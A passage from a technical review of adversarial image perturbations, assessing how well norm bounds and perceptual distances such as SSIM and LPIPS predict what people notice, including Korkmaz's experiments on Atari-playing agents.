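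However, the two limits for colour photographs were generous. An l_infinity limit of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, three times the usual 8/255. The l_2 limit of 6 is even looser, because changing all 3,072 numbers of such a photograph by 8/255 gives an l_2 norm of only 1.7. Sharif and colleagues found no published limit, so they chose 6 themselves, and they accept that lower limits might be sufficient. The comparison within each row still holds despite this objection. At the same l_2 distance of 6, people were right about 89% of one set and 57% of the other, a difference that the norm does not reflect.

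More recent attacks show the same thing at lower bounds. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, people compared attacks that all used a bound of 16/255 and found some easy to spot and others hard. The two least visible attacks differed slightly in norm, but people found them about equally hard to spot.

### Small changes that turn one thing into another

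A change within the bound can also alter what a picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes that make people read a different digit. For each norm, they started from 100 digits and counted a change as successful when at least 70% of the people who labelled the changed image agreed on a new label.

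| Limit | Found by a program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| l_0 | 55% | – |
| l_infinity: 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l_infinity: 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Few pixels had to change under l_0. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 26 changed pixels out of 784. It is an earlier paper by the same five researchers, used 40 people as judges, and reports the same success rates of 55% and 21%, so the two papers count as one finding.

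An l_infinity limit can allow an attacker to change one digit into another, even though real digits of different classes are far apart under l_infinity, as Goodfellow's slides show. The attacker does not have to produce a normal digit. A stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background is quite legible to a person, yet every pixel in it is within 0.4 of black.

Jacobsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a network that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, whichever is nearer. This makes it very robust to l_infinity changes, since raising a black pixel to 0.4 has no effect. But a picture that people read as a 4 can then become identical to one they read as a 1.

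Networks trained to resist norm-bounded changes can make the same mistake. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can make it give a wrong answer. The proof assumes that the right answer stays the same, but a change within that limit can turn a 3 into a 5 while the network still calls it a 3. On the digits that Tramèr and colleagues changed within the limit, the network agreed with people on 60% of those changed by a program and 12% of those changed by hand.

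An agent could learn the same kind of blindness. Training it to ignore every change to the simplified frame with an l_2 norm of up to 2.6 would mean training it to ignore the ball's disappearance.

Limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are 77 and 102 grey levels, and people can easily see changes of that size, so these results are little evidence about whether a change of 8/255 is visible. They are evidence against a weaker claim, that a bounded change preserves the image's content. Tramèr and colleagues give an example with photographs, in which two altered versions of a goldfinch picture are both at an l_2 distance of 19 from the original. One has a pineapple in place of the goldfinch, while the other has added random noise and still shows a goldfinch.

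To avoid this, a better distance would have to put every picture with the same content as the original closer to it than any picture with different content. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as recognising the content. With the distance and one labelled example of each class, one could classify any new picture, because the nearest example would always be of the right class. This result applies to every distance, not just to norms, but it concerns what pictures show and leaves open whether some distance could predict what people notice.

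The evidence that changes of 8/255 can alter content is much weaker. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports showing a lecture audience two small photographs changed within that bound. The audience overwhelmingly took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. But Fort chose the two pictures, gave the audience a short list of answers and published no counts. He was also defending his own method, and the pictures support that defence by suggesting that people would make some of the same errors. The pictures show that such changes may exist, but not how common they are.

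Fort mainly discusses a coding error in another team's attack on his defence. The team reported breaking it with changes of at most 8/255, but their program applied that limit separately to each of up to 20 rounds, so some changes reached 160/255. An example at 83/255 is obviously distorted, and anyone who looked at the pictures as well as the stated bound could have seen this.

### Would a smaller bound be enough?

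The natural response to these problems is to lower the l_infinity bound until nobody notices any change within it. A low enough bound must work, because rounding the values of an 8-bit image removes any change of less than half a grey level, wherever it is and whatever the image shows. It is an open question how far above half a grey level the bound can go before people notice some changes.

The best evidence comes from the study of bird photographs in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. Participants first saw two example pairs, each with a clean picture next to a changed one, at 8/255 in one pair and 1/255 in the other. They then missed almost all changes of 1/255, but flagged most pictures changed at 4/255 and even more at 8/255. The paper concludes that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks. False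 alarms could account for part of these rates, but not for their rise with the bound, because every participant judged pictures at every strength.

The same paper shows that attacks on undefended networks do not need visible changes. One network identified the bird species correctly in 73.7% of clean pictures, and changes of 1/255 cut this to 0.15%. A smaller bound therefore weakens the attack very little when the aim is to show that an undefended network is fragile.

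Attackers need larger changes to fool a network with adversarial training. One such network had an accuracy of only 34.6% on clean pictures, but its accuracy was still 27.8% at 1/255 and 13.4% at 4/255, then fell to 4.6% at 8/255. Better defences thus push attackers towards bounds at which people begin to notice the changes. Success at 8/255 against a well-defended network therefore does not show that an unnoticed attack would succeed.

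Studies disagree about how often people notice changes, even at the same bound. At 8/255, people flagged over 80% of the bird pictures but only 27.4% of the changed pictures in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. The studies used different pictures, attacks and instructions, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from the perturbations. But a reader who knows only that an attack stayed within 8/255 cannot tell which figure is the better guide.

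Some researchers have become more careful in what they claim. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) present 216,000 altered images for testing programs that detect AI-generated images. They decline to call the changes imperceptible, even at the lowest bound of 8/255. The average LPIPS, a learned distance between images that is zero for identical ones, is 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. They did not test whether people can see the changes, so their cautious wording is not evidence that the changes are visible.

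*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) likewise makes "no claim of invisibility" for its changes of 8/255. These changes have an average LPIPS of 0.067, slightly less than the 0.074 from cropping a picture by two pixels and resizing it, and much more than the 0.006 from resaving it as a high-quality JPEG. The paper says that a minority of the changes are perceptible on close inspection. This verdict is milder than the one on the birds, but it is not based on a count of what independent viewers saw.

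Researchers have attacked agents using bounds both below and above the point at which people start to notice changes. Huang and colleagues' limit of 0.001 is certainly too small to notice, because rounding removes the change. For the same reason, an attacker who can alter only a stored 84 by 84 frame could not make such a change. Zhang and colleagues defeated their Pong agent with changes of one grey level, the smallest that an 8-bit frame can hold. People almost always missed changes of that size in the bird photographs, but that result may not carry over to game frames, because feathers can hide a pattern that would show up on Pong's flat background. Rathbun and colleagues' budgets for world models went up to 16/255, twice the bound at which people flagged most of the bird photographs.

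## Perceptual distances and how far they match people

A perceptual distance is a formula meant to measure how different two images look to people. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, lists two, SSIM and LPIPS, among the usual measures of imperceptibility. Some attackers instead limit their changes by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move to turn one image into the other. Unlike l_p norms, all three depend on where the changed pixels are.

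### SSIM

SSIM, short for structural similarity, compares a small window x of the original with the same window y of the changed image. It uses the mean brightness μ of each window, the standard deviation σ of its pixels, and the covariance σ_xy, which is high when the same pixels are light in both windows. These give three terms:

- Luminance: (2μ_xμ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁), which is 1 if the windows are equally bright.
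- Contrast: (2σ_xσ_y + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂), which is 1 if their pixels vary equally.
- Structure: (σ_xy + C₂/2) / (σ_xσ_y + C₂/2), which is 1 if the light and dark parts coincide.

The constants C₁ and C₂ are small and prevent division by zero. Multiplying the terms gives the formula in its usual form:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μ_xμ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

Identical windows score 1 and the lowest possible score is −1. The score for a whole picture is the average over its windows.

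SSIM penalizes noise less on textured surfaces, where it is harder to see. Suppose every pixel goes up or down by 8/255 at random. With the usual C₂ of 0.0009, SSIM falls to about 0.48 on a flat background but only to about 0.98 on gravel whose pixels have a standard deviation of 0.15. The two changes have the same l_p norms.

The averaging is a weakness, however. In the simplified game frame with the white bar and the four-pixel ball, only 64 of the 6,084 windows of 7 by 7 pixels touch the ball. Deleting the ball therefore lowers the average to about 0.99, while noise of 8/255 lowers it to about 0.5. So an attacker can delete the ball under any SSIM limit that allows the noise, as with an l_2 limit.

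### LPIPS

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It compares images by what happens inside a neural network that has learned to classify photographs. Each layer of such a network has a grid of positions, and each position has a list of numbers called activations, one for each channel. A channel responds to some pattern, such as an edge or a texture. The calculation goes like this:

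1. Pass both images through the same trained network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position, divide the activations by their Euclidean length, so that their squares add up to 1.
3. Multiply each channel by a weight, which is larger for channels that matter more to people.
4. Subtract one image's results from the other's, square the differences and add them up across channels.
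5. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

In symbols, with ŷ for the normalised activations, w_l for the weights of layer l, and H_l and W_l for the height and width of its grid:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_lW_l) Σ_(h,w) ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ_l,hw − ŷ₀_l,hw)‖₂²

The sign ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. Suppose a network has one layer with two positions and two channels, and a change to the image turns the activations at the first position from (3, 4) into (4, 3). Normalising gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each channel. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the weighted differences are 0.2 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.05. If nothing changes at the second position, the LPIPS distance is the average over the two positions, 0.025.

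LPIPS is itself a squared l_2 distance. If φ(x) is the list of all the weighted activations, each divided by √(H_lW_l), the formula becomes ‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖₂². A limit on LPIPS therefore still describes an l_2 ball, but around the network's representation of the image instead of its pixels. This makes the distance sensitive to edges and textures, but errors in the network's representation also carry over to the distance.

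### Wasserstein distance

For the Wasserstein distance, one can think of brightness as sand lying on the pixels. Turning one picture into another means carrying sand between pixels, and each load costs its amount times the distance carried. If π_ij is the amount that goes from pixel i to pixel j and c_ij is the distance between them, then

W(x, x′) = min over π of Σ_ij π_ij c_ij

where the amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its old brightness and the amounts arriving must add up to its new one. Both pictures must therefore have the same total brightness, so deleting the ball has no Wasserstein distance unless one rescales the pictures first.

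This distance handles small shifts much better than pixel norms do. Moving the four-pixel ball in the game frame by one pixel gives a distance of 4, though the l_infinity norm of the change is 1, the maximum. However, if the white bar is one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel is harmless but gives a distance of 84. Moving the ball by 20 pixels gives only 80, and that is easily enough to make a player miss it. A limit that allows the bar's movement therefore also allows the ball's.

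Sen and colleagues found that earth mover's distance matches human perception poorly, but they tested a simpler version, which moves pixel values along the grey scale rather than across the picture. Their finding is therefore weak evidence about the version that attackers use.

### How often the distances agree with people

Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements. They used about 300,000 to fit the weights in LPIPS and the rest to test how well distances match people's judgements. The data set, BAPPS, consists of 64-by-64-pixel patches of photographs. Participants recruited online looked at an original patch and two distorted versions, and took about three seconds to choose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, small shifts, compression and the flawed output of image-processing networks.

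Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, report agreement rates for the BAPPS test set. They also scored the distances on the one-third of the comparisons where all five participants chose the same version.

| Distance | All 36,344 comparisons | The 12,227 unanimous ones |
|---|---|---|
| l_2 | 63.2% | 79.7% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 92.4% |
| DISTS | 68.9% | 91.3% |

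DISTS is a later distance that applies an SSIM-like formula to a network's activations and tolerates differences in fine texture. Guessing would score 50%. Even a perfect distance would score less than 100% in the first column, because people disagree. If four of the five people chose one version, the best possible score on that comparison is 80%.

LPIPS is clearly better than l_2 here, but SSIM is not. This is good evidence for learned distances, although LPIPS benefits from having its weights fitted to judgements of the same kinds of distortion. However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites a finding that a learned distance can agree less with people as its underlying network gets better at classifying.

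BAPPS contains no adversarial perturbations. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, filled this gap for older metrics. They attacked 12 photographs with six methods at five strengths each, which gave 360 changed pictures. Eighteen people in a laboratory saw each one beside its original and rated the difference from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). Fezza and colleagues then compared the average ratings with fifteen fidelity metrics and three norms. Some of the rank correlations, which are 1 if a measure puts the pictures in the same order as people do, were:

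| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.973 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 0.958 |
| l_2 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| l_0 | 0.915 |
| l_infinity | 0.645 |

The paper's conclusion that l_p norms are unsuitable for this purpose is fair for l_infinity, the norm that most attacks on agents use, but not for l_2, which ordered the pictures better than thirteen of the fifteen metrics did. PSNR scored the same as l_2 because it is a logarithm of the mean squared error and so always gives the same order. On a second measure, linear correlation after fitting a curve, l_2 did less well, with 0.914 against 0.977 for MAD.

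l_2 can do well here despite failing in Sen and colleagues' experiment because the attacks ranged from invisible to severe, and any measure that grows with attack strength will correlate well with ratings across such a range. The six attacks also resemble one another more than a rectangle on a cat's face resembles noise across the whole picture. Fezza and colleagues' result suggests that l_2 is a reasonable way to compare similar attacks at very different strengths. It provides little evidence about different kinds of change near the point where people begin to notice them, which is where an attacker would want to operate.

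Recent work has not settled on a measure that can replace human viewers. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* notes that researchers sometimes add human studies because computed measures do not always match what people see. Fazlija and colleagues have published more than 30,000 ratings of pictures from attacks without a pixel-norm limit, and propose that others use these ratings to build a distance that matches human perception better.

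### Why a good ranking is not a threshold

A distance that is excellent at picking the closer of two distorted patches can still be useless for setting an attack budget, which needs a threshold rather than a ranking. Suppose we multiply LPIPS by a different positive factor for each original photograph, such as 1 for one and 50 for another. Both patches in a BAPPS comparison come from the same original, so their order and the 69.8% agreement rate don't change. But a threshold of 0.2 now allows an unscaled LPIPS distance of 0.2 for the first photograph and only 0.004 for the second.

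Zhang, Isola and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to what is needed to set a threshold. Participants saw an original and a distorted patch for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and answered whether they were the same. This test compares changes to different originals. However, the researchers scored a distance by how well it ordered the pairs from most to least confusable, and the square of LPIPS would order them equally well. One would still have to find the value at which people start to notice a change.

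Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, looked for the distance at which people notice a distortion. They used people's existing ratings of the distorted photographs in the TID2013 collection to put all the distances on a common scale from 0 to 1. Five observers then made 1,500 choices between an original and a distorted photograph. When the distortion was at 0.44, they picked out the distorted photograph 75% of the time, a d-prime of about 0.95. The researchers then calculated how far a picture must rotate before each distance reaches 0.44, and measured how far it must rotate before people notice.

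| Pictures | Pixel distance (l_2) | SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2° | 2.9° | 3.7° | 1.2° |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 1.1° | 1.5° | 1.4° | 0.7° |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.19° | 0.15° | 0.15° | 0.11° |

People noticed rotations of ImageNet photographs only at about 3.6° (± 1.5°). LPIPS reached its threshold at a rotation 24 times smaller, and did no better than pixel distance. For sideways shifts, LPIPS reached its threshold at 0.05 degrees of visual angle, compared with 0.23 for people. An LPIPS limit set where people start to notice ordinary distortions therefore excludes many rotations and shifts that they would miss, so the limit is not necessary in the sense defined earlier. Raising the limit to allow those changes would also allow visible noise.

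The thresholds on digits were much closer to the human one, but this is not really a success because LPIPS is also poorly calibrated. The same LPIPS value corresponds to a rotation of 3.7° on digits and 0.15° on photographs.

Attacks at the same pixel bound also vary greatly in LPIPS. In Eddoubi and colleagues' data set of altered images, LPIPS at a bound of 8/255 has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Average SSIM falls from 0.85 at 8/255 to 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255.

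*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) uses a fixed threshold from earlier work by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, under which people can see a change if its LPIPS is above 0.5. Some evidence suggests that people see changes well below this. Eddoubi and colleagues' images have an average LPIPS of only 0.24 at a bound of 16/255. At the same bound, viewers in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* picked out the altered face 88.3% of the time, a d-prime of about 1.7 if the task was a forced choice. The two studies used different pictures and attacks, so this is only a hint. Measuring LPIPS and detection on the same images would be an easy check.

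### Small changes that overturn a perceptual distance

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so one would expect adversarial perturbations to distort it. Ghildyal and Liu tested this on the BAPPS comparisons on which people agreed unanimously. They altered the version that people had found closer to the original to try to make the distance rank it as farther. One attack could change every pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, about four grey levels, and another changed a single pixel. The table gives the share of correct rankings that each attack overturned.

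| Distance | Up to four grey levels everywhere | One pixel |
|---|---|---|
| l_2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS can use activations from either of two networks, AlexNet and VGG. Before any attack, both versions were more accurate than l_2, but small changes to every pixel overturned their judgments much more easily. DISTS was about as accurate as LPIPS and resisted that attack well, though it did badly against changes to one pixel. A learned distance therefore need not be as fragile as LPIPS when every pixel is changed slightly.

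Ghildyal and Liu did not run a viewer study; they looked at the pictures themselves and judged the changes imperceptible. Some of the changes may well be visible, particularly those to single pixels. Visibility matters less for the changes to every pixel, because the result only requires that people would still prefer the same version. An average change of 1.3 grey levels is unlikely to reverse a preference that all five people shared.

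An attacker can fool a distance without having access to it. Ghildyal and Liu used only LPIPS with AlexNet to make 2,726 altered patches, which combined slight warping with small changes in brightness, and then tested them on other distances. The patches overturned 43% of the correct rankings made by LPIPS with VGG, 33% of those made by DISTS, 26% by SSIM and 12% by l_2.

Attacks on ordinary classifiers can also distort LPIPS distances, even when they don't target LPIPS. appliedAI, a German organisation, attacked a VGG classifier and then swapped the perturbations between pictures. The swapped perturbations looked similar but mostly no longer fooled the classifier. LPIPS distances computed with VGG were clearly higher for the original perturbations than for the swapped ones. With AlexNet, the difference almost disappeared for attacks with an l_infinity limit, but not for those with a Wasserstein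 limit. A paper that reports LPIPS should therefore at least compute it with a different network from the one it attacked. appliedAI concluded that LPIPS is unsuitable for comparing different kinds of attack and that human surveys are still necessary.

### How well the repairs work

One repair, E-LPIPS, averages LPIPS over random transformations of the two images. It did not help much against Ghildyal and Liu's transferred changes, which overturned 33% of its correct rankings. Another, ST-LPIPS, alters the network so that small shifts matter less. The transferred changes overturned only 13% of the AlexNet version's correct rankings. But when Ghildyal and Liu attacked it directly on another collection of images, they overturned 82% of its correct rankings at 64 by 64 pixels, compared with 85% for ordinary LPIPS. The repair helped more at 256 by 256 pixels, where they overturned 48%, compared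 with 73% for ordinary LPIPS.

Ghazanfari and colleagues used adversarial training. Their R-LPIPS keeps the AlexNet network as it is and refits the channel weights on attacked comparisons. They measured agreement with people before and after an attack with a bound of 8/255 on one of the two distorted versions:

| Kind of distortion | LPIPS | LPIPS attacked | R-LPIPS | R-LPIPS attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
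| Noise, blur and similar | 74.6% | 64.2% | 70.9% | 66.3% |
| Made by neural networks | 83.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 75.2% |
| Enlarged pictures | 71.4% | 58.9% | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| Added colour | 65.5% | 58.7% | 65.6% | 58.0% |

The attack lowered LPIPS's score by 13.5 points on distortions made by neural networks, and the repair restored about five of them. The repair restored none on pictures with added colour, and it lowered the score on ordinary distortions by nearly four points when there was no attack.

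In a second experiment, Ghazanfari and colleagues looked for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel that made LPIPS as large as possible. LPIPS rose above 0.5 for nearly every picture, while R-LPIPS stayed small. They call such changes nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13 grey levels on the usual scale, and people in the study of bird photographs flagged most pictures changed by eight levels. The experiment shows that LPIPS can be made very large within a tight pixel bound, but it is less clear that the small R-LPIPS values match what people see.

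Distances like these also serve as limits for adversarial training. An LPIPS limit allows many kinds of change at once, such as small warps as well as noise, so a network trained against such changes may resist attacks that its designers did not foresee. Ghazanfari and colleagues tested two image classifiers trained in this way. Under two attacks with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, the better classifier was right on 26.6% and 9.8% of pictures, compared with 4.3% and 0.2% when the limit was 0.5 in R-LPIPS. They conclude that R-LPIPS yields stronger attacks, but R-LPIPS gives much lower values for small changes, so a limit of 0.5 probably allows larger ones. They report that the changes are invisible, but again without a viewer study.

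### From photographs to game frames

BAPPS and TID2013 consist of photographs, and the networks behind LPIPS were trained on photographs. A Pong frame has a flat background, hard edges and a few tiny objects. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues' thresholds shifted between photographs and digits, which are light shapes on black, as in Pong. This is a reason to expect a further shift for games. An LPIPS limit taken from photographs may therefore allow obvious changes in Pong or exclude changes nobody would notice.

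LPIPS handles small objects especially poorly because it averages over positions, as SSIM does. A few altered pixels are usually just a blemish in a photograph, but in Pong they can be the ball, which a person following the game watches far more than the rest of the screen. Participants in BAPPS, by contrast, judged isolated patches and had no task that made one part of the picture more important than another.

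Driving simulator frames are closer to photographs, so the thresholds might carry over better. But rendered roads and skies are often smoother than real ones, which makes noise easier to see, and a distant pedestrian may fill as little of the frame as Pong's ball. The safest course is to repeat Alabau-Bosque and colleagues' forced-choice experiment on frames from the simulator, with observers who are driving or supervising the car. These methods don't apply to the cart-pole task, where the observation is four numbers and there is no image for SSIM or LPIPS to compare.

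## The test on Atari-playing agents

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, used LPIPS to test norm bounds on trained agents. The experiment compared an attack that minimizes the pixel norm with six everyday image changes, such as a slight tilt or blur. In most cases the everyday changes did at least as much damage as the attack, at a smaller LPIPS distance from the original frame. They also defeated adversarially trained agents. Korkmaz therefore questions the use of norm bounds "as a metric of imperceptibility".

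The paper draws two conclusions from this, and they need different evidence. The first is that norm-bounded changes are not the least visible changes that can defeat an agent, which is a claim about what observers see. The second is that training an agent against norm-bounded changes does not protect it against other small changes. This concerns how well training generalises, and it would matter even if people saw all of those changes, since a driving agent has to cope with a knocked camera whether or not a passenger notices the tilt.

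### High-sensitivity directions

Korkmaz calls a change a high-sensitivity direction if it is perceptually small but costs the agent much of its return. Let ξ(s, π) be the change to observation s when the agent's policy is π, and let d be the LPIPS distance. For chosen limits ε and δ, the change must satisfy two conditions:

- d(s, s + ξ(s, π)) ≤ ε for every observation s.
- The expected return with the change is less than δ times the expected return without it.

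With δ = 0.5, the agent must lose more than half of its return. This only makes sense if the return is positive. An agent that averages −10 meets the second condition even if its return does not change, because −10 is less than −5. Here ε limits a perceptual distance, not a norm. Korkmaz does not fix a value for ε, but reports the average LPIPS over a game alongside the damage.

A stricter version of the definition requires the same change ξ(s) to work against every policy in a given set, so an attacker needs no access to the agent's network.

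In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) applied an earlier definition to pixel perturbations. That definition had one more condition. A small perturbation in the direction v had to cut the return sharply, while a random perturbation of the same length had to leave it almost unchanged. This can happen, for example, in an agent that scores each action by a weighted sum of the pixels. If w_b holds the weights for action b, adding a small multiple εw_b to the observation raises the score of b by ε‖w_b‖². It raises the other scores by less, provided their weights do not overlap much with w_b. The perturbation therefore favours b whatever the agent observes, but random noise has no such consistent effect.

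The 2023 definition drops the comparison with random changes, so we cannot tell whether a tilt in particular makes an agent fail or whether any change of that size would. Random noise with the same LPIPS as each image change would have been a suitable control.

To compare games with different scoring, Korkmaz converts each result into an impact score:

I = (score without the change − score with it) / (score without the change − lowest score)

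An impact of 0 means the change made no difference, and 1 means the agent got the lowest possible score. In Pong, an agent that falls from 21 to −20.8 has lost 41.8 of the 42 points it could lose, an impact of 0.995.

### Six image changes and a norm-minimising attack

The agents are deep Q-networks. Such a network learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return that the agent will get if it takes action a on observation s, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. Korkmaz tested them on five Atari games: BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, Riverraid and TimePilot. The six image changes were:

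- **Brightness and contrast.** Each pixel value s becomes αs + β. In Pong, α was 1.7 and β was 40.
- **Blur.** Each pixel takes the median value of the square of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels around it.
- **Rotation.** The frame turns about its centre, by between 1.4° (BankHeist) and 5° (TimePilot).
- **Shift.** The frame moves by up to two pixels sideways and up to two vertically.
- **Compression artefacts.** The frame loses fine detail, as in a heavily compressed JPEG file, which leaves blocky edges and ripples.
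- **Perspective.** The frame looks as if the camera stood at a slight angle. No corner moves by more than three pixels.

Each game had its own settings, which stayed the same for every frame.

For comparison, Korkmaz used an attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for image classifiers. Adapted to agents, it looks for the observation ŝ that solves

min ‖ŝ − s‖_p subject to argmax_a Q(ŝ, a) ≠ argmax_a Q(s, a)

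The attack finds the nearest observation, measured by a norm, on which the agent would choose a different action. It requires access to the agent's Q-network and a new calculation at every step. The image changes require neither, so they represent a much weaker attacker.

Every figure is an average over ten runs. Perspective did best overall, with a higher impact and a lower LPIPS than the Carlini-Wagner attack in all five games:

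| Game | Carlini-Wagner: impact | Carlini-Wagner: LPIPS | Perspective: impact | Perspective: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 | 0.066 | 0.998 | 0.040 |
| JamesBond | 0.451 | 0.262 | 0.865 | 0.012 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.996 | 0.014 |
| Riverraid | 0.928 | 0.271 | 0.968 | 0.042 |
| TimePilot | 0.567 | 0.134 | 0.624 | 0.044 |

In Pong, the perspective change and the Carlini-Wagner attack both made the agent lose almost every point, but the LPIPS distance for the perspective change was 44 times smaller. Across six image changes and five games, the image change had a lower LPIPS distance than the Carlini-Wagner attack in 27 of 30 comparisons. The exceptions were blur in BankHeist (0.167 against 0.066 for Carlini-Wagner), blur in TimePilot (0.201 against 0.134) and compression artefacts in TimePilot (0.159 against 0.134).

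The image change had the higher impact in 24 of the 30 comparisons, and did better on both measures in 22. Many of the differences in impact are small compared with the variation between runs. In TimePilot, for example, brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.663 with a standard error of 0.239. It is therefore fair for Korkmaz to say that the image changes cause "similar or higher" losses. Rotation has exactly the same LPIPS and standard error in Pong, at 3°, as in TimePilot, at 5°, which looks like a copying error. Correcting it probably wouldn't change the overall pattern.

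### Are the norm-bounded changes more visible?

An LPIPS of 0.613 is surprisingly large for an attack that tries to keep its changes small. Eddoubi and colleagues' altered photographs averaged 0.40 at a bound of 32/255. Zhang and colleagues defeated their Pong agent with changes of only one grey level. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same one-grey-level bound to defeat an undefended agent that had learned to play by a different method.

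So either the Carlini-Wagner search found changes much larger than necessary, or LPIPS gives very high scores to faint noise on Pong's flat background. We can't tell which from Korkmaz's table of results, because it lists the settings of five of the six image changes but not the norms of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations. In either case, the image changes were compared with one attack at one strength, and a weaker norm-bounded attack might have had a lower LPIPS than any of them.

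Sun and colleagues measured several strengths in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, and the order does reverse. They also report SSIM, which is 1 for identical frames, and the reconstruction error of a neural network that learned to compress and restore ordinary frames. A high error means that a frame is abnormal by that network's measure. The norm-bounded rows in the table are for PGD, a common attack that repeatedly adjusts a perturbation while keeping it within the bound.

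| Change to Freeway frames | LPIPS | SSIM | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded, 1/255 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 3.5 |
| Norm-bounded, 15/255 | 0.167 | 0.746 | 4.4 |
| Rotation by 1° | 0.035 | 0.824 | 6.4 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.046 | 0.943 | 15.3 |
| Shift by one pixel | 0.074 | 0.605 | 9.3 |
| Blur | 0.354 | 0.597 | 5.8 |

At a bound of 1/255, the norm-bounded change is the smallest by every measure. At 15/255, it has a higher LPIPS than every image change except blur. So whether norm-bounded attacks are more visible than image changes, as measured by LPIPS, depends on the bound.

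The measures also rank the changes differently. By LPIPS, shifting the frame by one pixel is a smaller change than the attack at 15/255, but by SSIM it is a larger one. By reconstruction error, the brightness and contrast change is the largest, although it is fairly mild by both LPIPS and SSIM. Korkmaz's ranking uses LPIPS alone, and another reasonable distance would have ranked the changes differently on these frames.

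#### Which way LPIPS errs

LPIPS could be unfairly biased in favour of the image changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack adds fine-grained noise, and Ghildyal and Liu showed that small changes of this kind can distort LPIPS even when people would hardly notice them. Adversarial changes often carry over from one network to another, so noise designed to mislead a Q-network may also affect the network behind LPIPS. The normalisation step in LPIPS also cancels much of the effect of a uniform change in contrast, which probably helps to explain why some very strong contrast changes got modest scores.

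There is also an error in the other direction. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that LPIPS reacts to rotations and shifts of photographs long before people notice them. If the same is true of game frames, LPIPS overstates how visible Korkmaz's rotations and shifts are, and their real advantage over the Carlini-Wagner attack is larger than the table shows. Also, since people see noise more easily on a flat background, a high LPIPS for noisy Pong frames may be partly correct. It is hard to tell which error is larger without asking people to look at the frames.

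#### Some of the changes are large

Korkmaz describes the image changes as "visually imperceptible" and shows sample frames from JamesBond and BankHeist. The settings make this hard to believe for some other games. In Pong, with α = 1.7 and β = 40, a black pixel becomes 40 grey levels lighter and a pixel at 100 becomes 110 levels lighter. If the program caps values at 255, every pixel at 127 or above turns white. In Riverraid, with α = 2.4 and β = −275, every pixel below 115 turns black and a mid-grey pixel at 128 drops to 32. Anyone who knew the game would notice this, yet the change's LPIPS distance was 0.215, lower than the Carlini-Wagner attack's 0.271.

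The settings for JamesBond are much gentler. With α = 0.9 and β = 20, no pixel changes by more than 20 levels. The LPIPS was 0.011 and the impact was 0.913, twice that of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Twenty levels is two and a half times the usual bound of 8/255, but an even change in brightness is much harder to see than noise of that strength, especially for an observer who has no original to compare it with.

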